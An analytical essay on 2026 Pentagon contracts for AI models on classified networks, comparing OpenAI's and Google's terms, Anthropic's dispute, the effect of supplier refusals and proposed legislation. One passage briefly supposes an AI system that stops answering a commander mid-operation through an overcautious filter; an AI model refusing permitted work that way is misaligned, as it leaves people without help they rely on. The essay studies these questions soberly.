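All three companies agreed to let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. OpenAI published extracts from its agreement the day after signing it. Google's terms became public mainly through a source who spoke to the news site The Information.

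| | OpenAI (February 27, amended by March 2) | Google (April) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | The model may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them, including to select targets, without appropriate human oversight |
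| Safety settings | OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" | Google must help adjust them when the government asks |
| Sight of use | OpenAI says it runs classifiers (filters that sort requests) and has cleared staff involved | None, according to The Next Web |
| Power to stop a use | OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke it | No "right to control or veto" lawful operational decisions |

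Under OpenAI's weapons clause, the model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control, the clause forbids nothing. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes could not loosen the limits. The published text gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons (January 25, 2023) but not for "Department policy", so a government lawyer might argue that the phrase means whatever policy is in force at the time.

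OpenAI's surveillance clause became stronger within days. The first version ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and tied even that to existing legal authorities. The amendment announced on March 2 bars any intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and specifically covers personal information bought from commercial sellers. This matters because a government can often buy data that it would need a warrant to collect, and Amodei had objected that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Of the published terms, the amendment is probably the closest to a real restriction beyond the law.

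The contract language OpenAI published still has gaps. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could allow the use of information about Americans that turns up in a search aimed at foreigners. OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement, but the published language does not include this promise.

Google's wording is weaker. It states that Gemini "is not intended for, and should not be used for" the disputed purposes without "appropriate human oversight and control", but nobody has published a definition of "appropriate". Read literally, the exception applies to surveillance too, so it might permit mass surveillance of Americans with a suitable official in charge. Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) describes the limits as recommendations that the government does not have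 to follow. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called them "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", as quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

The clause on safety settings may matter more than the wording of the limits. According to 9to5Google, Google must "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request". The government can therefore ask Google to relax a filter that might have caught a forbidden use. It is unclear from public reports whether Google may decline a particular request.

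If xAI's agreement limits use, those limits do not seem to be public. Fortune (2026) groups the company with OpenAI and Google as having accepted "any lawful purpose", which may be the only limit. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies about AI on classified networks on May 1, so there may be several more sets of terms that outsiders have never seen.

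OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms as OpenAI. Google signed a deal two months later, and its reported terms were more permissive. Either the Pentagon did not offer Google OpenAI's terms or Google did not insist on them.

Most of the contract record remains secret. The Intercept's lawsuit produced more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, many of them heavily redacted. By September 2026 the government had released only OpenAI's contract for classified networks. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that the full details of Google's contract are classified. OpenAI chose which extracts of its contract to publish, and a clause elsewhere in the contract could weaken them.

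### Is there evidence that the limits stopped anything?

There is no public evidence that a contract term has prevented the US military from using an AI model for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic's bans were in force for two years, with no known case of someone at the Pentagon wanting to break them and holding back. The Maduro operation came closest to a test, and in the end Anthropic said it did not object.

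The documented refusals came from technical limits, and the known case among them involved an agency doing legitimate work. Legitimate users are probably more likely to report a refusal. A public health official complains, the complaint gets into a court record, and the supplier fixes the problem. An analyst whose request for illegal surveillance fails has good reason to keep quiet or rephrase the request. The record would therefore look much the same even if trained limits had also blocked some bad uses.

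The evidence that OpenAI can shape contract terms is a little better than the evidence that it can stop a forbidden use. If its account is accurate, it kept the Pentagon from putting a demand for "minimal refusal rates" in the contract. It also obtained the amendment on purchased data. Neither shows what happens when a classifier flags a request that a commander considers lawful and urgent. The company claims full discretion over its safety systems but has also agreed to all lawful purposes, and the published extracts do not settle which takes priority if the two conflict.

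### Too little control, or too much

The evidence that helped Anthropic in California also showed that it could not enforce its usage limits. It had no back door or remote "kill switch", and the Pentagon, which had audited its Anthropic technology for malicious software, never claimed to have found any. A company without access to the system cannot assure its employees or the public that it would notice a breach of its limits.

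The D.C. Circuit majority still saw a risk, reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude again each time it trains a new version and that the Pentagon cannot rely on models "trapped in amber". It accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but held that the definition of a supply-chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had too little control over Claude to enforce its two bans, but the court thought it had enough to endanger the military.

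The military's worry is reasonable. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold critical technology, alter it, or set conditions on it can create an operational risk without intending sabotage. If a commander's system stops answering during an air raid, the danger is much the same whether the cause is malice or an overcautious filter. A ship under attack could not wait for a repair as the CDC could.

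Under its agreement, OpenAI claims far more technical control than Anthropic ever had, yet the Pentagon signed with it on the day that President Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic. So control alone did not make a supplier unacceptable. The Pentagon may have cared more that Anthropic claimed a right to forbid uses, while OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and presented its controls as part of the service. It may also have just needed a replacement quickly.

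That tolerance could end. A company that runs and updates filters on the Pentagon's requests affects how its product works more directly than one that trains a model and hands it over. Under the majority's reading of the law, OpenAI's safety systems could become grounds for excluding it if it had a dispute with the Pentagon. Judge Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

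A firm could ease the dilemma by asking for more information about how its model is used and less power to intervene. For example, Claude Gov's risk scores could go to a cleared inspector outside the military chain of command, who would report suspicious patterns to Congress and tell the firm only whether its terms had been kept. The firm would have evidence of a breach but no way to interrupt an operation. Anthropic's offer to grant exceptions by telephone did nearly the opposite, since it involved the company in a live decision without letting it see the rest of the military's use. The Pentagon might still object that patterns of use reveal its plans, and the inspector would have to be independent in practice. None of the published terms includes such an arrangement, though OpenAI's cleared researchers could do part of the inspector's job.

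### Is refusing classified work the only guarantee?

Google's protesting employees argued in April 2026 that the company could be sure of avoiding association with these harms only if it rejected "any classified workloads". Their premise was sound because, as The Next Web pointed out, Google cannot see how the military uses Gemini on a classified network. Four months later, Lin found that Anthropic could not see how the military used its model either, even though it had negotiated much firmer limits.

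Their conclusion holds if the company wants a guarantee. Every other control leaves some chance that a forbidden use will happen unseen, and Google had agreed in its deal to help relax its own filters. Turner reached a similar view of the deal but had also looked for a middle course. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he recounts proposing his own framework to management, but it was not evaluated.

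Even refusing all classified work would have guaranteed less than the letter suggested. Gemini was already available to three million Pentagon personnel on unclassified systems, and purchased data about Americans need not be secret, so someone could analyse it there. Google had also just released Gemma 4, a smaller model that anyone may download and run, and it could no more see how the military used a downloaded copy than a classified one. When Google left Project Maven, the company that took over some of its work went on using Google's ordinary cloud. To rule out involvement, Google would have had to stop all service to the military and perhaps stop releasing open models, which is much more than the employees asked for.

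The letter's guarantee also covered only Google's association with harm, not the harm itself. With OpenAI and xAI already on the classified network, Google's absence would have prevented little by itself. The employees could reply that a company is responsible first for what its own products do. That is a serious moral position, but it gives no reason to prefer Google's terms to OpenAI's if the company does take the work. For a firm that has decided to stay, running its own filters and having cleared staff who can object are more useful than a sentence about what the model "should not" do. OpenAI claims to have both, but so far the public has only its word that they work.

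## How much depends on whether the military can go elsewhere?

When Google's employees asked the company to turn down classified work in April 2026, OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to do that work. Dow was in a similar position with napalm. American Electric was supplying it within about two months of Dow's contract running out. Managers can argue that the firm would lose business by refusing and that nothing would change for anyone else. If they are right, a supplier has little influence unless its product is hard to replace.

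### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

In his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (published in Polish as Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument that refusing a job makes no difference if someone else will do it. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons, even though he thinks his country should not do this research, because he knows that someone equally qualified will take it if he declines. Glover noted that people defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. The same argument would excuse a hired killer or a police torturer, since somebody will always take those jobs. Most people would reject that conclusion, but Glover thought the argument was very hard to answer for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

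Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, thought the common reply "What if everyone did the same?" failed. A fair version of the question has to include all the relevant facts, so it becomes "What if every qualified scientist took such a job when an equally good scientist would otherwise take it?" Again, little would change.

Glover gave more weight to side effects. The scientist who declines may find more useful work, while his replacement might not otherwise have looked for any. His refusal may influence colleagues, and he can campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job, he may lose the self-respect he needs to act well in the rest of his life. Glover also described "spirals", in which the number of people who do something affects how many others do it next, as in a run on a currency. But he accepted that a scientist with a large family, no other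 prospects and no standing among his colleagues might still do better to take the job.

A leading AI firm has far more standing than that scientist, so its example matters more, but that example can either encourage or discourage other firms from refusing. Anthropic showed them that a supplier could refuse the Pentagon, and the government then showed them how a firm might suffer for it. OpenAI and Google signed on the Pentagon's terms during or after the dispute. A firm that suffers for refusing could start a downward spiral in which other firms become less willing to refuse.

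Glover was also sceptical of refusing simply to keep one's hands clean when taking part would lead to a better result and other people would suffer for the refusal. If a rival would do exactly the same work, only the firm loses by refusing, and its wish not to be involved is easier to defend. But refusing still gives the firm no influence over how the military uses the technology.

Glover assumed that the replacement would be just as good. For suppliers this is often untrue, because a replacement can arrive late, cost more or do the job worse. Delay and cost both mattered to the states that had trouble finding execution drugs. Lower quality is a more troubling argument for refusal, because a worse substitute may do more harm with each use. If the second-best model identifies targets less accurately, a refusal could lead to fewer strikes but more civilian deaths.

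### How much of a use does a refusal prevent?

A simple formula combines most of these replies. Over a chosen period, the share of a forbidden use that a refusal prevents is

**e × [g + (1 − g)(1 − s)]**

- **e** is the share of the use that the refusal actually reaches. It falls below 1 if the customer has stocks or old copies, or can ignore the limit without the supplier noticing.
- **g** is the fraction of the period in which the customer has no replacement.
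- **s** is the share of the use that rivals supply once they have stepped in.

The refusal stops everything it covers during the gap, and afterward only what rivals do not supply. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Case | e | g | s | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals need three months of a year to step in, then supply 80 percent | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 40% |
| The same, but the refusal reaches only half the use | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
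| The old supplier keeps serving until rivals are ready | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 20% |
| The same handover, but rivals supply everything | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| A three-month gap, and most rivals refuse too | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 85% |

In the first row, the gap prevents 25 percent of the use. Rivals then supply only four-fifths of the remaining 75 percent, which prevents another 15 percent of the use.

The share of military use that a refusal prevents depends on the period measured. A two-month gap, like the one after Dow's contract ended, is about 17 percent of one year but only about 6 percent of three years. Unless rivals hold back too, that share shrinks over time, so one firm's refusal mostly delays the use.

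The six-month phase-out, during which Anthropic had to keep serving the Pentagon, removed most of that time. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, notes that the military used Claude in its attack on Iran less than a day after Trump announced the ban. McNamee, in the news site Capital Brief, cites a *Washington Post* report that the military would keep using Claude until a replacement was ready.

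Without the phase-out, the gap could have been long. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Switching is slow because staff have to remove each connection between Claude and other software separately, and any new model must pass security reviews before it can run on a classified system, according to Scientific American.

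Anthropic also wanted to avoid an abrupt gap. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been discussing a "smooth transition" with the Pentagon in case the two sides could not agree. This was responsible, since soldiers were relying on the software during a war. But a firm that arranges an orderly handover to a willing rival gives up most of its power to prevent the uses it objects to.

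If Anthropic's two bans stayed in force during the phase-out, the military could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare without breaking them while it waited for another model. For those two uses, g would then be above zero. But Anthropic could not check whether the military kept to the bans, so it is hard to say how much use they prevented.

The formula counts uses but ignores how much harm each one does. It also assumes that rivals would supply no more than the old firm, although a model that is faster or refuses fewer requests could increase use. Most importantly, it omits how a refusal affects later decisions. A refusal might help persuade Congress to pass a law, even if it prevents no uses this year. The customer might also respond by never accepting a supplier's limits again, including after a refusal that prevents 40 percent of uses.

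### How many suppliers does the Pentagon have?

The Pentagon's Emil Michael told reporters in September 2026 that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake, regardless of any dispute with Anthropic. By then the Pentagon had many more suppliers. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a War Department press release of May 1, lists eight companies that had agreed to supply its classified networks for "lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

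The military has fewer models to choose from than the number eight suggests. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle matter to it mainly as cloud providers, and Nvidia is best known for its chips. The German broadcaster DW describes Reflection as a startup making powerful open-source AI, but the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that it had not yet publicly released a model. That leaves three firms with well-known models of their own, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which now owns xAI), so the military could still replace any one of them.

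The models also seem close enough for the Pentagon's purposes. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He was defending his own decision, so this is weak evidence about quality. An anonymous official told Vincent that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. He blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which did not let him build agents or connect it to his inbox, so his complaint was more about how the Pentagon had set up its models than which ones it had chosen.

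Michael also said the leading model changes every month, or perhaps every week. If so, a firm that is hard to replace today may not be for long. Anthropic seems to have kept some leverage through Mythos, so a supplier may be easy to replace for summarising reports but hard to replace for finding software flaws.

Replacing Claude was slow, but the Pentagon had nearly finished by September. On September 10, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest was on track to move by the end of the month. The work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved months earlier.

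The next firm to refuse will probably be easier to replace than Anthropic was. Much of the delay in 2026 came from getting new models approved and connected, and the Pentagon will not have to repeat all of that. It says it is designing its systems to avoid "vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* on August 31 that users of GenAI.mil could choose among three companies' models. If one of the three withdrew, many users could switch the same day, without a phase-out.

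Having several suppliers also helps the Pentagon in negotiations. Warren's letter cites a *New York Times* report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections. Biddle reported that the Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a model that would rarely refuse requests, a demand that would be harder to make with only one possible supplier.

Outsiders cannot tell whether any of the eight companies insisted on limits. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* supposes that the other seven accepted the same terms as OpenAI, but Google's reported terms were looser. Warren asked Hegseth for all eight contracts and whether the Pentagon had failed to reach agreement with any other company. A company that refused quietly would have set no example for the others.

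Freely downloadable models further strengthen the Pentagon's position. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the military can run a copy on its own machines and the developer cannot take it back. A licence might forbid certain uses, but the developer could not check whether the military complied. The military or a contractor would still have to adapt the model, test it and keep it running.

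How well a downloadable model can replace a commercial one depends on the task. Sorting millions of messages by topic does not need the best model, so a downloaded one might do most of what a surveillance programme needs even if it is months behind the commercial leaders. The lag would probably matter more for a system that has to plan and carry out long operations. In the formula, downloadable models keep s above zero even if every commercial supplier refuses. If they could do half the work and were ready at once, a refusal by every company would prevent at most half the use.

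### Why joint refusal can work where one refusal fails

Suppose three firms can each do all the work the Pentagon wants. If one or two refuse, the rest supply everything. Leaving aside downloadable models, the Pentagon lacks a supplier only if all three refuse. Each firm can therefore truthfully say that its own refusal would make no difference as long as another is willing to supply, although together the three could prevent the use.

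Glover compared all-or-nothing cases like this to an election, in which one vote changes nothing unless the result is very close. He took a different view of harms that build up gradually. In his example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, so no single bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but together they take everyone's dinner. Glover thought each bandit was responsible for a hundredth of the harm. AI suppliers are probably somewhere between the voters and the bandits. Their models have different strengths, so each refusal takes something away from the military, but much less than the refusing firm's share of the work.

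Firms may fail to refuse a use together even if they all dislike it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the only two suppliers would lose 10 in business by refusing and values preventing the use at 15. If both refuse, each is better off by 5. If only one refuses, the use goes ahead and that firm loses 10. Neither will want to refuse first unless it is confident that the other will follow.

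Confidence that the other firm will also refuse may not be enough if the government offers more money. Joint refusal is worth 5 to each firm, so a firm that could win extra business worth 3 by breaking ranks would still prefer to refuse, but one that could win 8 would do better to supply. The government can also raise the penalty for refusing. If it goes from 10 to 20, even a successful joint refusal leaves each firm worse off by 5, and neither will want to try it. The measures against Anthropic probably discouraged other firms from refusing, whether or not that was their purpose.

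The Internet Governance Project concludes from the dispute that an accommodating competitor can immediately undercut a company that sets limits. OpenAI signed on the day of Anthropic's deadline. Its request that every company get the same terms could have stopped the firms from competing to offer the fewest limits, but it seems to have failed. The drug companies did better, and more than twenty of them had limited sales to prisons by 2016. They acted at different times and under pressure from campaigners and European export rules, and none of them was competing for a large prison contract. Even then, some states found alternatives, eventually turning to nitrogen or firing squads.

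In late February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees tried to unite the companies by signing an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their leaders to refuse the same two uses that Anthropic had refused. The letter was a sensible response to the problem of trust, because it showed each company that people inside the other also wanted to refuse. But employees could not commit their companies, and neither company's managers publicly promised to refuse if the other did. By the end of April, both companies had accepted the Pentagon's terms. The April letter to Google's chief executive came from Google's staff alone.

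An open agreement between the companies to sell only on certain terms could also violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had jointly stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city paid them more. In 1982 the Court had protected a boycott of white merchants by Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, but it said the lawyers' case was different because they wanted a financial advantage for themselves.

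AI firms that refused surveillance work on principle would have motives similar to the boycotters'. But they would also be competitors fixing terms for a shared customer, and it is hard to predict how a court would treat them. The Justice Department, which enforces the act, is part of the government the firms would be refusing.

Companies can avoid much of this risk by deciding separately. One firm can publish its limits and leave the others free to copy them, as the drug makers largely did. This is slower than an agreement, and no firm is bound to continue. Companies are also generally allowed to lobby Congress together for a law, which would apply to all of them, so they wouldn't have to trust each other to keep to the same limits.

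### A model of exit and voice

Economists have studied a similar problem among investors and consumers. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) uses Albert Hirschman's distinction between leaving and staying to argue, and compares how well each gets polluting companies to clean up. In the model, exit means selling a company's shares or boycotting its products, and voice means voting as a shareholder.

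Each company in the model can be clean or dirty. A dirty company does environmental damage of *h*, which it can avoid by paying a fixed cost of *d*, so cleaning up is worthwhile for society only if *h* is greater than *d*. Some people are "socially responsible", meaning that they give the welfare of others some weight, λ, between 0 and 1, when making decisions. A purely selfish person has a λ of zero.

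Voice works well in the model because voting for a clean company costs each shareholder almost nothing. Suppose a company with a million equal shareholders causes damage of 100 and could clean up for 60. Cleaning up would cost each shareholder 0.00006 and leave society better off by 40. A shareholder who gives other people's welfare a weight of just 0.01 values that gain at 0.4, so he votes for the clean technology. If most shareholders are even slightly responsible and the vote is binding, the company makes the best choice for society.

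Exit works less well than voice. When responsible investors sell their shares, the price falls and selfish investors buy more of them, which partly cancels the effect. The same happens when responsible consumers boycott a product. Only people who care a lot about others will take part, and if even the most responsible are unwilling to pay most of the clean-up cost themselves, nobody exits. Exit can also do harm by pushing companies to clean up when this costs more than the damage. Exit does better than voice when most investors are selfish. They would vote against cleaning up, so voice achieves nothing, but exit by a responsible minority may still persuade some companies to change.

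The selfish buyers resemble AI firms that take over a contract another firm has refused. Both make refusal less effective and less attractive. Broccardo and colleagues also found that exit is even weaker when people cannot commit to it or do not know what others will do, a difficulty that Google's and OpenAI's staff faced.

Other parts of the model do not fit military suppliers. Its shareholders have a binding vote, while an AI firm can only negotiate with the Pentagon. The model gives little reason to expect much from voice if that means asking a customer to reconsider after it has already decided on "all lawful uses". The model's investors are also so numerous that none of them matters much alone, but a supplier can be very important to its customer, as Anthropic was while Claude was the only AI model on the military's classified systems. Exit by such a firm could have more effect than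 the model suggests, though the Pentagon can reduce that effect by adding suppliers.

The model also assumes that everyone knows how much damage a dirty company does. In the military disputes, people disagree about whether a use is harmful at all, so a responsible general and a responsible engineer might vote in opposite ways. The model does not include a customer that punishes those who leave. Its results apply more directly to a firm's shareholders, who could vote on whether it should accept military work, as Dow's shareholders did on napalm in 1971.

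## Should the firm, the military or the law set the limits?

A supplier may be able to limit how an army uses its product without having the right to do so. In 2026 the Pentagon and its supporters argued that elected leaders and commanders should set the limits. Anthropic and much of the technology industry answered that a seller may set terms and a buyer may refuse them. Others thought the limits belonged in legislation. These views lead to different advice for a firm choosing between partial refusal and full exit.

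### The case for leaving it to elected leaders

When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, he wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief. He accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Despite the insults, he had a serious argument about accountability. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary or cut funding, but they have no such power over the chief executive of a software company, who must also consider sales.

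Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration, put the argument more carefully after Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August. He agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review by invoking national security. He also accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought it could not expect "the benefits of becoming embedded in military systems while reserving a private veto".

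On this view, a firm should either accept every lawful use or stay out, so full exit is more respectable than partial refusal. The military can plan around a supplier that never signs, but if a supplier signs with conditions, a commander may discover them in the middle of an operation. The problem would grow with the number of suppliers, since an officer using several models would have to remember what each company had forbidden.

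The argument is weaker against Anthropic than against a supplier that adds limits after the military has come to depend on it. Anthropic's military terms always included its two bans, and US defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, before the Pentagon demanded a change in autumn 2025. The government also showed little respect for the right to decline that Thayer described. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to make Anthropic supply Claude without the bans, then told defence contractors to stop all business with the company. If a firm may decline, it should lose only the contract for doing so.

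Legal limits also depend on who decides what is lawful. *A Cookie for Dario?* (Dash, 2026), a blog post by a technology entrepreneur, argues that nobody can trust the administration's promise to keep to lawful purposes, because it has also described the repeated bombing of targets in international waters as lawful. Whatever one thinks of those strikes, the government that carries out an operation also gives the first legal opinion on it, and if the operation is secret, there may never be another.

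### The case for letting sellers set terms

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company was claiming military expertise. He wrote in a January 15 email that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", including how they fail. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the email in its August order. Amodei was also willing to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, so in his account Anthropic was only stating the terms on which it would sell.

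Four trade associations defended this idea in a brief filed with the D.C. Circuit in April, TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). They argued that the Pentagon had turned an ordinary disagreement about commercial terms into a security finding. Since 1994, federal law has directed agencies to prefer commercial products that meet their needs, and the associations said that both sides had relied on commercial contracting for decades. They also argued on free-speech grounds that the government was trying to make Anthropic alter an "expressive product" and was punishing it for its views.

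Most commercial terms cover matters such as payment, copying and liability. A government has better reasons to reject a term about how an army may find or kill people than to reject these. It is still not wrong for a seller to ask for such a term, and in this case the buyer had agreed to it.

The claim that makers know their products' failures best is only partly convincing. The Internet Governance Project supports it, noting that companies know their own systems in more detail than governments do and often act sooner on the risks. It also gives a reason why loose contract terms might cause mistakes, which is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine that is usually right. Police forces that relied too heavily on facial recognition have arrested the wrong people. If a contract demands little human judgment, operators may gradually stop exercising it.

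Knowing how a product fails justifies a warning more easily than a ban. Drug makers know the risks of their drugs, yet American doctors may generally prescribe approved drugs for unapproved uses. By that analogy, Anthropic would publish Claude's error rates in identifying targets and leave the decision to generals. The analogy is imperfect because doctors who misuse a drug can be sued or lose their licence, while people hurt in a mistaken air strike rarely have any such remedy. A supplier therefore has more reason to refuse in advance.

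This view defends partial refusal, but it gives the firm only the right to ask for limits. It is also closer to Thayer's position than the public quarrel suggested. Both sides accept that a firm may decline to sell and that the Pentagon may buy elsewhere. They disagree over whether a supplier's limits may stay in force once the military depends on its product, and over how far the government may go beyond ending the contract.

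### Responsibility for the uses a firm allows

Some critics think that Anthropic got too much credit. Dash was glad that it refused but thought this was the least anyone should expect of a company. He also thought that refusing suited Anthropic because it kept expensive employees happy, protected its reputation among programmers and spared it the tedium of building features for the Pentagon. He called it almost an easy decision. He was writing the day after Trump's order, and Anthropic's later forecast of billions of dollars in lost revenue makes the decision look much harder.

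A more damaging criticism is that a firm that refuses two uses still shares responsibility for the rest. Protesters at Microsoft took this view, and kept demanding a complete break after the company disabled a few services for one Israeli intelligence unit. The UN Guiding Principles partly support the criticism, since a company can contribute to a customer's abuses, or be directly linked to them, even if it has refused other uses.

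Anthropic's permitted uses, which ranged from foreign intelligence to the war with Iran, were far broader than its forbidden ones. A narrow ban could even do some harm if employees and the public assume that someone has examined every other use and found it acceptable.

Anthropic could reply that it never claimed to be neutral about the uses it allowed, and that it left particular operations to the Pentagon's judgment. Like Herbert Doan, Dow's president during the napalm protests, it judged the government as a whole and then supplied it, but with two exceptions.

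The criticism therefore depends on whether the permitted uses were wrong, not on how many uses the firm refused. Someone who thinks the war with Iran was unjust has good reason to find a partial refusal inadequate, because only full exit would end the company's part in it. Someone who thinks most American military work is legitimate will not think the firm shares any guilt, and may think that leaving would wrong the soldiers who rely on the software.

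### The case for legislation

In October 2026 the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, called on Congress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* to write limits into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. It wanted the act to require the Pentagon to uphold safety, ethics and its legal obligations as it develops military AI.

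Legislation has clear advantages over a contract. It can bind the military whichever supplier it uses, including when it runs a downloaded model that has no supplier to object. Congress has to pass it in public, while the terms of most AI contracts are secret. A law also applies to firms that never objected, as the EU's controls on execution drugs and the American export rule on South Africa did.

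People who think the law should set the limits value partial refusal and full exit mainly for the laws they prompt. A firm that keeps its model out of a surveillance programme achieves little if a rival's model does the work, but its refusal may show legislators a gap in the law that they can close.

The Internet Governance Project wants legislation to support private limits as well as replace them. Its proposed laws would reward companies for keeping meaningful safety standards, protect them from retaliation, and deter them from giving up their principles under government pressure. Such protection could reasonably stop penalties like the ban on contractors, but it could hardly make the Pentagon buy from a company whose terms it rejects, so the company would still lose the contract.

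Two objections deserve more attention. Legislation is slow, so suppliers have to decide in the meantime. Congress may also permit the use that the firm refused.

### What the law allows now

An "any lawful use" clause protects people only as far as the law does, and surveillance law leaves a wide gap. Government agencies may buy location data from phone apps, browsing histories from data brokers and financial records from other companies. The Internet Governance Project says that analysing all this used to be too slow to help much in watching a whole population. AI removes that obstacle, and under current law the government may use it to build detailed profiles of Americans' lives.

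Anthropic therefore asked for a clause against the bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information, and the Pentagon refused, by the Project's account. But within days the Pentagon accepted an amendment to OpenAI's contract that covers personal data bought from commercial sellers. This suggests that the Pentagon could accept something like the limit itself and objected partly to who was asking and how, though the two clauses may have differed in ways that mattered to its lawyers.

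The main rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the directive does not require a person to control the weapon manually. A person could assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own.

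If Sayler is right, a weapon that picks its own targets can be lawful. Her reading also weakens a limit in OpenAI's contract, which bars its model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or policy "requires human control", because a policy that requires human judgment may not trigger that clause.

The directive does require senior officials to approve most such weapons twice, before formal development and again before use in operations. But the deputy defense secretary can waive the review for an "urgent military need". One of the officials who can ask for a waiver is the under secretary for research and engineering. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, held that post during the dispute.

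The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, and so far Congress has mostly required it only to report decisions after making them. The NDAA for 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The 2026 act requires an unclassified notice within 30 days of a waiver, giving the reason for it, the weapon and its duration.

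Thayer's side can answer that closing these gaps is Congress's job, and that a company has no mandate to do it by contract. That is a good answer if Congress acts, but otherwise accountability for secret uses depends largely on officials overseeing themselves.

### What Congress has done since the dispute

Democrats introduced most of the bills that followed. By early June 2026, Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin each had a proposal on autonomous weapons or military AI, as did Senator Mark Kelly with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced another on June 8. Two days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 NDAA, and its Republican majority accepted text that largely follows the Coons-Reed bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*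 (2026).

The committee's draft would turn the directive's standard of human judgment and its review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop them on its own. It would also define the standard better, by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, stop it and take manual control, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would require the Pentagon to collect reports of failures and near misses, and would bar it from using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

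In some ways this goes well beyond Anthropic's contract, because it would apply to every supplier and create records that an inspector could check, which Anthropic never had. But the committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. It assigned testing of the weapons to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. A firm that refused in order to prompt legislation would have to accept that legislators had considered one of its two bans and chosen to regulate the weapons instead.

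The Arms Control Association found the draft's protections against surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills. The draft also leaves out Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons.

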